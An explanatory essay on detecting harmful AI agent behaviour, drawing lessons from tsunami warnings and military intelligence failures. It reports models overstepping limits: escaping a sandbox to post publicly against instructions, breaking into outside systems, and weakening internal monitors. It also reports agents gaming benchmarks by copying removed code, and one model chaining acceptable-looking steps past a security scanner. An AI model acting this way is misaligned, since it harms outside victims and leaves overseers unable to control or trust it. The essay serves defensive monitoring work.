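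The drawing can also omit an exit that nobody intended to create. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, which the company uses for messaging, but the contest's instructions asked for submissions on the public site GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to block outside access, and then submitted its results to GitHub. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen and used the method. An alert at the last exit may come too late unless the system can also hold the data there.

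Guarding assets is less useful when the harm lies in the meaning of an answer. Advice on committing fraud reaches a user through the same chat window as any other advice, so a developer who monitors that window must still judge every answer. The same is true when an agent uses an authorised tool for a purpose nobody intended. Chetan Arora, a software researcher at Monash University, told The Indian Express that current monitors are particularly likely to miss such uses.

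A tripwire is a planted asset that no legitimate task requires, such as a fake password or the record of a customer who doesn't exist. Anyone who uses it has probably gone beyond their task, whatever route they took. Suppose that in the deployment with a million sessions a day, two of the ten harmful sessions and one harmless session touch a tripwire. Two of the three alerts are then true, a precision of 67%, compared with 0.9% for the monitor that examined every session. But recall is only 20%, because the other eight harmful sessions don't touch a tripwire.

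Planting more tripwires raises recall. If an intruder opens three of 100 files at random, the chance of opening at least one fake is about 14% when five of the files are fake and about 49% when 20 are. More fakes also catch more innocent activity, such as backup software that copies every file or an agent that lists the contents of a folder. The developer can reduce these false alarms by raising an alert only when someone tries to log in with a fake password, rather than when someone reads it, but the alert then comes later. A model that recognises the fakes can avoid them, so they have to be convincing.

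### Ranking unusual actions for people to read

Flagging departures from normal is more useful if a person decides which of them are harmful. Zhong and colleagues call this unsupervised monitoring. Hodoscope, the tool they presented in April 2026, looks for actions that are common in one group of sessions and rare in others. The groups may be different models doing the same tasks, or one model working under different conditions. The tool works in five steps:

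1. It splits each session into single actions, such as running a command or editing a file.
2. A language model summarises what each action did and why, in about 20 words, and leaves out details of the particular project.
3. A second model converts each summary into numbers, and the tool uses these to place similar actions close together on a two-dimensional map.
4. At each point on the map, the tool takes the density of actions from the group under review and subtracts the average density of the other groups.
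5. It ranks the actions for a reviewer, favouring those that are over-represented in the group and far from the ones it has already selected, so that the reviewer doesn't read the same thing repeatedly.

The researchers measured how many actions a reviewer would have to read, in the tool's order, to reach the first one that was itself misbehaviour. They tested the tool on agents from three coding benchmarks: SWE-bench; Commit0, in which agents rewrite code that someone has removed from a project; and ImpossibleBench, whose tasks an agent can pass only by cheating. They averaged the results over ten runs.

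| Benchmark | Hodoscope | Without comparing groups | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit0 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| ImpossibleBench | 4 | 62 | 91 |
| SWE-bench | 3 | 4 | 29 |

Hodoscope reduced the reading by a factor of 6 to 23 compared with random order. Comparing groups made a large difference only on ImpossibleBench. On the other two benchmarks, a version that simply favoured the group's most common kinds of action did almost as well.

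On Commit0, the tool revealed a flaw that nobody had reported. The original code was still in the project's history, and some agents had copied it. After the maintainers removed the history, MiniMax-M2.5's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%, and the scores of four other models fell by about 12.5 points each. All the scores are multiples of 6.25%, as they would be with 16 tasks, so the four smaller drops may represent only two tasks each and could partly be chance. MiniMax-M2.5's larger drop is stronger evidence that removing the history lowered scores.

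Zhong and colleagues report neither precision nor recall, because Hodoscope only suggests actions for a person to read and does not label them as harmful or harmless. Measuring recall would also require a count of all the misbehaviour in the data, including kinds nobody has recognised. A reviewer who finds a problem in the first action therefore can't tell how many other problems remain. The researchers used fixed rules to decide which actions counted as misbehaviour, so the ranks don't measure whether a reviewer would recognise an unfamiliar trick. In their own case studies, they recognised each problem within ten minutes, after reading at most 12 actions.

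The misbehaviour in these tests was far more common than ten harmful sessions in a million, making up 1.1% of actions on ImpossibleBench. The researchers acknowledge that misbehaviour in only a few sessions may not form a visible cluster, and that the comparison adds little if all groups misbehave equally often. Hodoscope is therefore better suited to finding a trick that a new model version uses repeatedly than to finding an isolated attack.

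Once a reviewer has found a new kind of misbehaviour, the developer can add it to the list of known patterns. The researchers tried this by adding six examples from ImpossibleBench to the instructions of several monitors. At a false alarm rate of 5%, recall rose from 36% to 44% for GPT-4.1 but fell from 86% to 58% for GPT-5.4-mini, a stronger monitor. The researchers suggest that the examples may have led the stronger model to focus on those tricks and reason less broadly. A developer should therefore test an updated monitor on other kinds of misbehaviour before replacing the old one.

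### Sequences of acceptable steps

Hodoscope compares single actions, so it can miss harm that arises only when actions are combined. OpenAI encountered such a case during limited internal use of a model designed to work for long periods without supervision. The model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem it had been asked to solve. A security scanner blocked its first attempt, but the model then got past the scanner through a series of steps that could each look acceptable. It wrote in its comments to the user and in its reasoning that it was trying to get around the scanner.

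After this and similar incidents, OpenAI paused access to the model and built a monitor that examines everything the model has done so far in a session (its trajectory). The monitor looks for signs that the model is bypassing a safety boundary or a limit set by the user. It can pause the session and alert the user, who examines the work and can let the model continue if the alarm was false.

Combinations of steps can be more informative than single steps. Suppose that opening a customer record, compressing a file and contacting an outside address each occur in one session in 100. A rule against any one of them would flag 10,000 of a million daily sessions. If the steps were unrelated, only about one session a day would contain all three, but they also occur together when customers ask for a copy of their data. If the agent handles 500 such requests a day, a rule against the combination would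 raise 500 false alarms a day. To separate a leak from a legitimate request, the monitor also needs to check what the user asked for.

Some sequences of actions are suspicious in almost any task. In one incident, an OpenAI agent collecting public data on medical spending was denied access to an Australian government website and then tried another way to get in. Arora told The Indian Express that monitors should treat this sequence as a warning sign. The typical false alarm would be an agent that finds a broken link and looks for another copy of the same public document. Arora also points out that a monitor needs a clear statement of what the agent may do, which many organisations never write.

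OpenAI tested the new monitor by replaying a small set of sessions in which the model had previously misbehaved. It reports that the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour and that everything they missed was low severity. It gives no recall or false alarm rate, and the replayed model did not always repeat its earlier actions. The severity ratings are also debatable, since one missed action was a command that would have stopped every process the model could stop on its machine, and it did no damage only because it timed out. OpenAI says the first version was deliberately conservative and that it has since reduced unnecessary interruptions. It had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks after restoring access, but this is a small sample because the period was short and use was limited.

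Reading whole trajectories takes a lot of compute. If a monitor rereads everything after each step, it reads about 500,000 steps in total over a 1,000-step session. Checking every 50 steps reduces this to 10,500, but an agent can take up to 50 steps between checks. A developer can check both single actions before they happen and the whole trajectory at intervals. Neither check covers cooperation between agents in separate sessions.

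### The 2018 tsunami from Anak Krakatau

On 22 December 2018, a large part of Anak Krakatau, a volcanic island between Java and Sumatra, collapsed into the sea. The resulting tsunami killed about 430 people, who received no warning. According to the European Geosciences Union (EGU), the local warning system, like most tsunami warning systems, responded only to earthquakes.

There was some reason to rely on earthquakes. *Volcano generated tsunami recorded in the near source* estimates that large earthquakes cause about 80% of tsunamis, while landslides and volcanoes cause only about 10%. But Earth Observatory of Singapore's *The Child of Krakatoa Awakes* notes that researchers had modelled such a collapse at this volcano in 2012 and calculated that the waves would reach the shore in about 30 minutes. Scientists had therefore foreseen the kind of harm, the place and one possible route, but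 the warning system did not cover that route.

The volcano had also clearly departed from its normal behaviour. Walter, Haghshenas Haghighi and colleagues (2019), in *Complex hazard cascade culminating in the Anak Krakatau sector collapse*, reconstructed the preceding months from satellite and ground data. From 30 June, the volcano gave off about 100 times as much heat as its long-term average. The flank that later collapsed had been moving slowly since at least January, and it sped up from about 4 to 10 millimetres a month. Nobody was monitoring this movement systematically, and the earthquake stations on the mainland could hardly record anything so slow.

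People could not have used an alarm for abnormal activity to decide when to leave the coast, because it would have started in June and continued for almost six months. The eruption had generally weakened since mid-October, and the last burst of heat, a few hours before the collapse, was smaller than several earlier ones. Walter and colleagues report that scientists still do not agree on which signs reliably precede such a collapse. The abnormal activity provided strategic warning but not tactical warning. The most immediate sign, a small earthquake or explosion, came about two minutes before the collapse.

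The earthquake stations did record the collapse. According to TheScienceBreaker's *A Ghost Tsunami without warning*, the local network measured an event of only about magnitude 3.3, but slower ground vibrations could have shown that it might cause a tsunami. Walter and colleagues calculated a magnitude of 5.3 from those slower vibrations. The usual measure of earthquake size had left out most of the useful evidence that the sensors captured. Analysing the slow vibrations in real time would add one more known pattern to the system. *Long-term deformation of coastal volcanoes in SE-Asia* describes a later survey of ground movement at 20 coastal volcanoes in Indonesia and Papua New Guinea. Both methods help with collapsing volcanoes, but not with tsunami causes that nobody has listed yet.

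Every tsunami crosses the water, so a sea-level sensor can detect one whatever its cause. Indonesia had no tsunami buoys at the time because of vandalism, limited budgets and technical problems, according to AFP (2018). Countries also normally place such buoys along the boundaries between tectonic plates, where they expect earthquakes. David Rothery, a planetary scientist, told AFP that even a buoy right next to the volcano would have given very little warning. But *Volcano generated tsunami recorded in the near source* reports that the waves took 35 to 60 minutes to reach the coasts of the strait, and argues that rapid detection and an efficient alert system could have prevented deaths. Those arrival times support the paper's argument, provided that an alert could have reached people on the beaches within minutes.

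A buoy beside the volcano gives the most lead time but covers only that volcano. A gauge at the shore detects waves from any source, but too late to evacuate that shore. An AI developer faces the same trade-off between a monitor early on a known route and one at the last exit. But the developer, unlike someone facing a wave, can hold outgoing data at the exit until a check is complete.

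## Wrong assumptions about when the danger comes

A check at the exit can hold back stolen data only if it is running when the data arrive. Whether it is running depends on what the developer assumes about timing. Suppose a company fears that one of its AI agents will break into an outside system, and it has a monitor that recognises such break-ins well. It can still miss one by making any of four assumptions:

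- The risk begins at public release, so the company switches the monitor on that day. The break-in happens during a test a month earlier.
- The lead time (the time between a warning and the harm it warns of) will be at least two days, so the company plans to assemble a response team when the first signs appear. The first sign comes an hour before the break-in.
- A break-in takes weeks, so reviewers read alerts only on weekdays. An agent completes one between Friday night and Monday morning.
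- Three quiet months mean that the danger has passed, so the company switches the monitor off. The break-in happens in the fourth month.

A more accurate monitor would not have helped in any of these cases.

### The October 1973 war

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel at about 14:00 on 6 October 1973, the Jewish holy day of Yom Kippur. Israel's defence plans relied on calling up reservists before a war began, but most of them were still at home. The Agranat Commission (1974), a government inquiry led by the head of Israel's Supreme Court, found that intelligence officers had received numerous warnings in the days before the attack. They could also see forces of unprecedented size along the borders.

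The officers misread this evidence because they had already decided when a war could begin. They believed that Egypt would not attack until it had enough air power to strike deep inside Israel and paralyse the Israeli air force at its bases. Syria, they thought, would attack only together with Egypt. Israelis called this theory "the conception". The commission found that it was obsolete by the time of the war. Because the officers still believed it, they had to find another explanation for every sign of an attack, and they decided that the Syrian forces were there for defence and that the Egyptians were holding an exercise like those of earlier years.

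*Israel* (1974), another English text of the commission's report, describes a meeting that Prime Minister Golda Meir held on 3 October. Arye Shalev, the head of intelligence research, told her that war did not seem likely, because he saw no change in how the Arab states judged their own strength. Nobody at the meeting disagreed. Meir put the border situation on the agenda for the next regular Cabinet meeting, on 7 October, but the war began on 6 October.

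The same belief limited what the officers tried to find out. Colonel Menachem Digli testified that he had asked two or three times a day for permission to switch on special listening devices in Egypt, according to The Times of Israel's *New Yom Kippur War testimony details the failures*. Eli Zeira, the director of military intelligence, refused until midnight on Friday, 14 hours before the attack. The commission also criticised Zeira for not using other available means of gathering information. Keinon reports in *Protocols show officer reprimanded for '73 warning* that, according to declassified records of the commission's hearings, one intelligence officer was reprimanded for warning that Syria would attack.

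Zeira's second assumption was that he could give the army enough warning of an all-out war to call up the reserves in an orderly way. He had promised this warning, usually given as 48 hours. The commission found no grounds for such an absolute promise, but the army had based its defence plans on it and had no detailed plan for its regular forces to hold both fronts alone after a surprise attack. In effect, the army assumed that the fighting could not develop faster than the reserves could arrive.

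The warning finally came on the morning of the war.

| Time on 6 October | Event | Time left before the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 04:30 | Zeira reports that war will begin at 18:00 | 9 hours 30 minutes |
| 09:05 | Meir approves a call-up for defence | 4 hours 55 minutes |
| 09:25 | Meir approves a full call-up | 4 hours 35 minutes |
| 12:00 | The Cabinet meets | 2 hours |
| 14:00 | Egypt and Syria attack | None |

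The army had expected 48 hours for an orderly call-up and got less than five. About half of the lead time had passed before Meir approved the full call-up. The commission found that the four-hour error in the expected time of the attack also disrupted the deployment of the regular forces, especially along the Suez Canal, where tank units were not in their planned positions when the attack began. Israel eventually stopped both invasions, but 2,688 of its soldiers died in the war, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Reopened Yom Kippur War archive reveals new docs from Arganot Commission*.

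The commission recommended removing Zeira, Shalev and the chief of staff, David Elazar, from their posts. It also blamed the government's reliance on a single organisation to assess intelligence, which left ministers with no second opinion to compare with Zeira's. It did not hold the defence minister directly responsible, and it praised Meir for ordering the full call-up. Her government fell anyway, and Israel State Archives' *The Demand to Investigate the Yom Kippur War* describes the controversy over the report as still active.

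The commission thought that Elazar should have recommended a partial call-up at the start of the week, and a large one by Friday morning, even if the enemy's intentions were still unclear. It argued that fully alert enemy forces faced a much weaker Israeli line. This advice did not require anyone to predict the day of the attack, though the commission had the advantage of hindsight, and a call-up for every Egyptian exercise would have been expensive.

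### A warning that gives no date

Israel's plans relied on the evidence becoming clear shortly before an attack. Cynthia Grabo, a US intelligence analyst, argued against this expectation in an article on the problem of timing from the early 1970s. The most visible preparations for an attack are large movements of troops and supplies, which often begin weeks or months ahead. Once these are complete, the enemy can attack at almost any time. The remaining steps, such as staff meetings and final orders, are easy to hide. Watchers may therefore see activity fall in the last few days and wrongly find this reassuring.

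Even a well-informed source can give a date that turns out to be wrong, because attackers change their plans. Grabo cites Barton Whaley's data on 162 operations with a planned date, of which about 44% started late, 5% early and 51% on time. Before Germany invaded western Europe in 1940, a senior German intelligence officer secretly told the Dutch about nearly every date Hitler set. Hitler reportedly postponed the attack 29 times. When the officer gave a week's notice of the real date, the Dutch did not put their forces on alert.

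Grabo concluded that strategic warning is "a forecast of probable attack" and need not say when the attack will come. Analysts have a good chance of judging correctly whether an enemy is preparing to attack, but they are less reliable on whether the preparations are complete and least reliable on when the enemy will strike. A warning without an exact date can still be useful. In the summer of 1945, Japanese observers concluded that Soviet forces would be ready to attack them in Manchuria at any time after 1 August. The attack came on the night of 8 August. The Japanese had no immediate warning, but Grabo thinks their forces were almost certainly on high alert.

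An expected date can also lead people to relax too soon. By 1 August 1968, Soviet and allied forces were largely in place to invade Czechoslovakia, and US analysts gave their firmest warnings at about that time. When the Soviet Union then reached a political agreement with Czechoslovakia, the analysts began to emphasize the threat less, although the forces around the country were still growing. The invasion began on 20 August. A US warning report predicted a North Vietnamese offensive in Laos every week for eight weeks from October 1969. Its writers still thought the prediction was right, but they dropped it because readers had started to doubt it. They renewed it in January, and the offensive came in mid-February.

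How much a quiet period should reassure people depends on how soon they expected the attack. The earlier formula for a month without a detected disease applies here if we replace the chance of detection with the chance that a coming attack would have started by now. Suppose analysts start with an 80% probability that an attack is coming. If only 30% of such attacks would start within three weeks, three quiet weeks lower that probability to about 74%. If the analysts wrongly believe that 90% would start by then, the same three weeks will lead them to lower it to about 29%, and they may send the troops home.

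Grabo says that her examples are typical, but all of them ended in an attack. They do not show how many similar build-ups ended peacefully, which a government would need to know to decide how long to stay on alert.

### AI systems before release

In the main incidents of 2026, models did harm while their developers were using them internally. Yet developers often concentrate their safeguards on a model's public release, as if the danger began there. OpenAI attributes most of the intrusion at Hugging Face to a research prototype that it never intended to release. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which three Claude models, one of them an internal research model, broke into the systems of three real organisations. The OpenAI agent that got past a block on an Australian government website for Medicare statistics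 also ran on an internal model, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. OpenAI described that work as an internal evaluation.

In the cybersecurity tests, both companies had removed the safeguards that their public products use, because they wanted to measure everything the models could do. Anthropic says its usual safeguards would have blocked the behaviour. Such a test requires removing the filters that stop a model from attacking, but not the monitoring. A monitor that only alerts a person does not stop the model from showing its abilities, although a model that notices the monitor may behave differently. Anthropic also points out that developers test models before release because they do not yet know what the models can do. The safeguards are therefore off when the developer knows least about the model.

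The law may rest on the same assumption about release. Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, this duty begins only when a company places a model on the market, so it may not apply to the prototype that carried out most of the break-in. On that reading, the duty could still cover part of the incident, because agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model available to customers, also ran code on a Hugging Face server. Whether a company has to report a break-in would then depend on which of its models was involved, even though the choice of model makes no difference to the victim.

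A developer may also expect an agent's escape from its test environment to give some warning before the agent harms anyone outside. In July, OpenAI's agents first reached the public internet on the 8th and broke into Hugging Face's servers on the 11th, so a monitor that recognised the escape immediately would have given about three days' warning. Anthropic and Irregular, the company that ran the test environment for Anthropic's models, both thought that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The models could reach the internet without escaping, so a monitor that waited for an escape would have given no warning.

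The harm can also spread faster than people expect. The Next Web reports that much of the damage at Hugging Face happened within 13 hours. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How an OpenAI Agent Breached Hugging Face* counts 17,600 actions over four and a half days, or about 160 an hour. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that the intruder moved through the company's systems over a weekend, and that the company has since improved its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. In one of Anthropic's tests, a Claude model uploaded a malicious software package to a public registry, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it during the roughly one hour it was available.

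Finally, developers can stop watching too early, because the danger can outlast the activity they have identified. OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, after fixing the flaws behind an earlier compromise, and the new intrusion began the next day. On 19 July, six days after the activity at Hugging Face ended, agents running a different model found keys that the earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain control of an internal system. By 23 July, OpenAI staff had reported shutting down all work involving the prototype's model family, but they later found another version and shut it down on 29 July. Singh's simulated attacker deliberately exploited the same mistake by waiting for certification before acting.

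### How long it took to notice the incidents of 2026

The table below separates detection from disclosure to the victims and to the public. The Hugging Face intrusion has two rows because the victim and the developer discovered it separately.

| Incident | When it happened | Who recognised it, and when | Detection delay | When the victims were told | When it became public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
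| Hugging Face, as seen by the victim | 11–13 July | Hugging Face, around 13 July | About two days | Found it themselves | 16 July |
| Hugging Face, as seen by the developer | From 8 July | OpenAI, 20 July | 12 days | 20 July | 21 July |
| Anthropic's three breaches | The earliest in April; exact dates unknown | Anthropic, 23–24 July | 12 to 16 weeks for the earliest; unknown for the rest | 27 July, but one could not be reached by 30 July | 30 July |
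| Australian Medicare portal | From 18 June | OpenAI, in August; exact day unknown | 6 to 11 weeks | 10 September | 23 September |

Hugging Face's detection date is approximate. In its disclosure on 16 July, the company said only that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week", but *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face shut the agents out two days after the break-in on 11 July. The company noticed the attack with an AI system that sorts through security data, but did not know where the attack came from. OpenAI made the connection a week later, after an alert about its own systems.

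In the other incidents, the developer found the problem by reviewing old records. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an investigation would examine why Australian government systems had also missed the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). The registry's security system automatically removed the malicious package after about an hour, which stopped part of the harm, but neither Anthropic nor the security company whose credentials the model had stolen realised what had happened.

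The Medicare case shows why it helps to consider detection and disclosure separately. OpenAI first emailed the Australian agency 84 days after its agent first entered the portal. OpenAI took between 44 and 74 of those days to notice the breach, and the other 10 to 40 to report it. A better monitor would have shortened only the time to notice the breach. The email went to a public inbox that staff checked once a day, and the agency took another five days to inform the country's cyber security centre. Tom's Hardware describes a reporting policy that OpenAI published on 16 September, which puts cases affecting other organisations on a "Slow Track" for security reasons. Delaying public reports may be sensible, since details could help other attackers, but that doesn't justify a delay in telling the victim.

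### Incidents missing from the table

A table like this makes detection look faster than it is, because it cannot include incidents that nobody has found yet. Suppose ten incidents happen every month, and people notice half of them after one week and half after 26 weeks. A list of incidents that both happened and came to light in the last three months would contain only the first kind, and fewer than half of all the incidents in that period. The average delay would appear to be one week, although the true average is 13.5 weeks. Statisticians call this right truncation. Harms that nobody ever notices will be missing from the table however long one waits.

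The table also depends on which developers have searched their old logs. Anthropic began its review because OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face incident two days earlier. It searched 141,006 test runs and found the three breaches in six of them, or about one run in 23,500. Without the review, those breaches might still be unknown, and Anthropic's record would look better. A developer that never searches will have no late discoveries to report, so the table can't show which developer's systems are safest.

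Reporting dates can also distort a trend. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an entry in an international incident database, is dated 1 September, although the breaches happened between April and July. A researcher who counted incidents by entry date would see a rise in September that reflected only when people learned of them. It is better to count by event date and treat recent months as incomplete, since later discoveries will add to them. To estimate how many incidents remain undiscovered, developers can review a random sample of old sessions, including sessions from tests that ended without an alert.

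## Monitors that stop working without notice

A test run that ended without an alert may have been harmless, or its monitor may not have been working. A monitor can stop working in five main ways.

| Failure | Example |
|---|---|
| Never installed | A team starts a new group of agents, and nobody connects their logs to the monitor |
| Switched off | An engineer turns the monitor off for a test and forgets to turn it on again |
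| Overloaded | The monitor can check 50,000 agent steps a minute and skips the rest when there are 200,000 |
| Cut off from people | The monitor raises alerts, but they go to the inbox of someone who has left the company |
| Altered by what it watches | An intruder or an agent interferes with the monitor or with its records |

Each of these can be a silent failure, a loss of detection that raises no alert. Most monitors send a message only when they find something, so in all five cases the people on duty see what they would see if the deployment were safe. An overloaded monitor can be especially misleading because it still sends some alerts and appears to work.

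The last row describes something that has already happened. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed two cases in which its agents had weakened internal monitoring during ordinary engineering work (Ghaffary, 2026, *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior*).

### How much silence can reassure when the monitor may be dead

Frequent false alarms make a broken monitor easier to notice. The monitor in the million-session deployment normally raises about 1,009 alerts a day, so a day with none would almost certainly mean it had broken. But a monitor for a rare and serious harm might raise one alert a month on average, and would then have about a 79% chance of raising none in a given week even when it works perfectly.

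Partial failures are hard to notice even in a monitor that raises many alerts. If the monitor stops receiving the sessions that produce 3% of its alerts, the daily count falls from about 1,009 to 979, which is within the usual chance variation of about 32. The monitor then misses all the harm in those sessions, and the developer needs many days of counts to notice the failure.

The possibility that a monitor has stopped working also limits how strongly a long silence can show that a harm is absent. In the earlier example of silent months, the harm has a 50% chance of being present and, if present, a 60% chance of being detected each month. If the harm cannot arrive later and the monitor certainly works, six silent months reduce the probability that the harm is present to about 0.4%.

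Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the monitor has been broken from the start. A broken monitor is silent whether or not the harm is present, so its silence is not evidence either way. After six silent months, the probability of harm is about 9.4%, and further silence can't bring it below 9.1%. The probability that the monitor is broken has risen from 10% to 18%. A developer would then learn more from testing the monitor once than from another year of silence.

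### Two monitors with a shared weakness

The obvious way to protect against a monitor failing is to add a second one. Two monitors that each miss 10% of harmful cases together miss 1%, if their misses are independent and an alert from either is enough to flag a case.

Monitors in the same company are seldom independent. They may read the same log, run on the same servers or send alerts through the same channel, and a fault in any of these disables both. Suppose a fifth of each monitor's misses have a shared cause of this kind. The 10% then consists of 2% that both monitors always miss together and 8% that each misses separately. The pair misses

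2% + (8% × 8%) ≈ 2.6%

This is more than two and a half times the figure for independent monitors. The calculation assumes that both monitors examine the same activity, that a shared cause always disables both, and that all other misses are independent. It also assumes that shared and separate misses never coincide, an assumption that makes little difference when both are rare.

| Share of misses with a common cause | Missed by two monitors | Missed by three monitors |
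|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 1.8% | 1.1% |
| 20% | 2.6% | 2.1% |
| 50% | 5.3% | 5.0% |

When a fifth of misses have a common cause, adding a third monitor lowers the combined miss rate only from 2.6% to 2.1%. Halving the share of misses with a common cause would lower it to 1.8% with only two monitors. A developer with two monitors may gain more by giving them separate logs and ways to reach people than by adding a third.

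Developers rarely know the shared fraction. They could count how many past failures affected both monitors, but the record is usually short. If none of ten past failures had a common cause, the true share could still be as high as 26% at 95% confidence.

The average miss rate also doesn't show when the misses occur. A monitor that misses 10% of harmful sessions at random will probably catch an attacker who keeps trying, but one that is down for a tenth of the year has the same average and misses everything during that time. The most damaging common cause of failure is the harmful event itself, because the monitors then fail when people need them.

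### Tohoku, 2011: instruments that went off scale

On 11 March 2011, a magnitude 9.0 earthquake, the largest ever recorded in Japan, sent a tsunami onto the country's Pacific coast. About 20,000 people died or went missing. The Japan Meteorological Agency's *Lessons learned from the tsunami disaster* (2013) explains why its first warning was too low. The agency had about 280 seismometers reporting in real time and issued the warning within about three minutes, as planned, but it estimated the magnitude at only 7.9. A magnitude 9.0 earthquake releases roughly 45 times as much energy as a magnitude 7.9 one.

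The agency chose its fast measure of magnitude because some tsunamis reach Japan's coast within minutes. It uses the strongest shaking in waves with periods of up to about five seconds. Above a magnitude of about 8, a larger earthquake produces much larger slow waves but hardly changes these waves, so the measure stops rising. As at Anak Krakatau, the usual measure of size left out the slow vibrations that contained most of the evidence. According to *First Results of the 2011 Off the Pacific Coast of Tohoku Earthquake*, the agency's revised figure on this scale was still only 8.4 at 16:00, more than an hour after the earthquake.

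A second measure, moment magnitude, includes the slow waves and normally takes about 15 minutes to calculate. It was supposed to correct the first, but the shaking had pushed most of the necessary instruments in Japan off scale, so the agency could not produce it in time. Both measures failed because the earthquake was so large.

The agency raised its forecasts only when instruments at sea showed the wave itself, beginning with a buoy about 10 kilometres offshore.

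| Time | Basis for the forecast | Miyagi | Iwate | Fukushima |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14:50 | Magnitude of 7.9 | 6 m | 3 m | 3 m |
| 15:14 | Offshore buoy | Over 10 m | 6 m | 6 m |
| 15:31 | Buoys and coastal gauges | Over 10 m | Over 10 m | Over 10 m |

Surveyors later found traces of waves up to 16 metres high at Ofunato in Iwate, where the first forecast had been three metres. The wave damaged coastal gauges or washed them away before it peaked, so the one at Ofunato recorded a maximum of "8.0 meters or higher". Power cuts and broken data links stopped other observations.

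Nobody had an obvious reason to doubt the first estimate of magnitude 7.9, because researchers had expected an earthquake of magnitude 7 to 8 in that area. An error from an instrument might have worried the forecasters more than a plausible number did.

The agency did not use better information that existed at the time in its warnings. Segawa, in *Correct magnitude of March 11 quake not used in tsunami warnings*, reports that one of the agency's observatories calculated the correct magnitude of 9.0 ten minutes after the earthquake. The agency also had no procedure for updating warnings from seabed pressure gauges farther out, which could have given an earlier sign than the buoy.

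The Japan Meteorological Agency thinks the low forecasts may have led some people to believe the sea walls would protect them. Early bulletins also reported observed waves as low as 0.2 metres, which may have delayed or interrupted evacuations. The agency does not estimate how many deaths resulted from either.

The agency has since installed 80 instruments that can record very strong shaking without going off scale. It also checks for signs that the fast measure is too low, such as an unusually wide area of strong shaking. If it finds any, it bases the first warning on the largest earthquake considered possible in the area and describes the expected wave as "huge" instead of giving a height. Some first warnings will therefore overstate the danger, but the agency prefers to start too high because a power cut may prevent a second warning from reaching people. While a major warning is in force,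 the agency no longer announces the heights of small early waves, only that it is observing them.

An AI monitor can have a similar ceiling. If it reads only the first 100 steps of each session, a 10,000-step attack can get the same low score as a harmless session that began the same way. The developer can apply the agency's remedy by marking any longer session as unmeasured and sending it for review.

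### The Gaza border, 7 October 2023

Israel's border with Gaza had a $1.1 billion barrier with radar, cameras and other sensors, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *How Israel failed to anticipate Hamas*. Hamas-led attackers broke through it on the morning of 7 October 2023. By the Israeli army's figures, 1,320 people died that day and the attackers kidnapped 251.

An army inquiry into intelligence gathering on the border found that only three of the area's five surveillance balloons were working before Hamas attacked, Israel National News reports. It also found that Hamas could see a control room for the border lookouts at the Nahal Oz base and had collected a lot of information about it.

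The attackers then targeted the sensors. Ynet's *IDF probe* reports that an army inquiry into the fall of the Paga outpost found that Hamas struck and disabled intelligence-gathering systems in the sector at the start. Israel National News, citing Channel 12's account of the army's operations inquiry, reports that drones disabled observation systems, although commanders had considered an attack from the air unlikely. The New York Times reported soon after the attack that drones had destroyed communications towers as well as surveillance towers. When an army loses both at once, it loses the information from its sensors and also the reports from people who could have filled the gap.

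The drones' share of the damage is disputed. Israel Hayom (2025) cites a source saying that the explosive drones sent against the border defences caused no significant damage. Other weapons could still have done so. According to the Jewish Virtual Library, a Hamas plan that Israel obtained in April 2022 called for drones and snipers to disable the cameras. Both the method and the kind of harm were therefore known in advance.

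Some systems failed without a direct attack on them. At Kibbutz Nahal Oz, a village near the base, power cuts stopped the security cameras, according to Ynet. Israel Hayom (2025) reports that the bombardment also cut power to the kibbutz's electric gates, so a force that arrived at 06:49 could not get in. The loss of power hindered both detection and response, and adding cameras on the same supply would not have removed this common cause.

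Some monitoring on the border still worked, however. Ynet's *Lone guard, breached fence, abandoned posts* summarises the army's inquiry into the Nahal Oz base. A lookout there reported the first attackers at 06:31, before they had broken through the fence, and others reported breaches at 06:33 and 06:38. By 06:42, the lookouts' commander had described the positions of both sides to all the forces in the sector. The lookouts also tried to call for mortar fire from Paga, but communication problems and the fighting there prevented it. At 07:08, more than 40 attackers broke into the base. Sixteen lookouts were among the 53 soldiers who died there.

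Headquarters knew early that an attack was under way but badly underestimated its size. At 06:38, the division responsible for Gaza declared its highest infiltration alert, assuming that about 70 attackers were crossing at four to eight places. The first wave had 1,175 attackers, and attackers used 59 routes over the whole day. At 08:29, headquarters was receiving reports of only 55% of the incidents in progress in the border communities. By 10:00, the figure for the wider region was 61%. These times and figures come from the army's inquiry into its operations directorate, as reported in Ynet's *Minute by minute, IDF orders issued in response to 1st wave*.

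As in Tohoku, the alarm sounded quickly, but the first estimate was far too low and the event had damaged the means of correcting it. A village that sent no reports might have been safe, or its defenders might have been dead, besieged or without power. A developer can avoid this ambiguity by showing the number of alerts from each part of a deployment alongside the time that part's monitor last reported. A part whose monitor has stopped reporting then appears as unknown instead of as having no alerts.

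The official record is still incomplete. Most of the findings above come from the army's investigations of itself, and the police and the Shin Bet, Israel's internal security service, did not cooperate with the operations inquiry. On 31 December 2025, the High Court halted the state comptroller's review of the attack, according to Ynet's *Netanyahu submits response to state comptroller on Oct. 7 failures*. Israel still had no state commission of inquiry on the third anniversary of the attack. Helm (2026), in *Will Israelis ever find out what failures led to October 7 rampage?*, reports that critics fear the delay makes lost evidence and confused testimony more likely.

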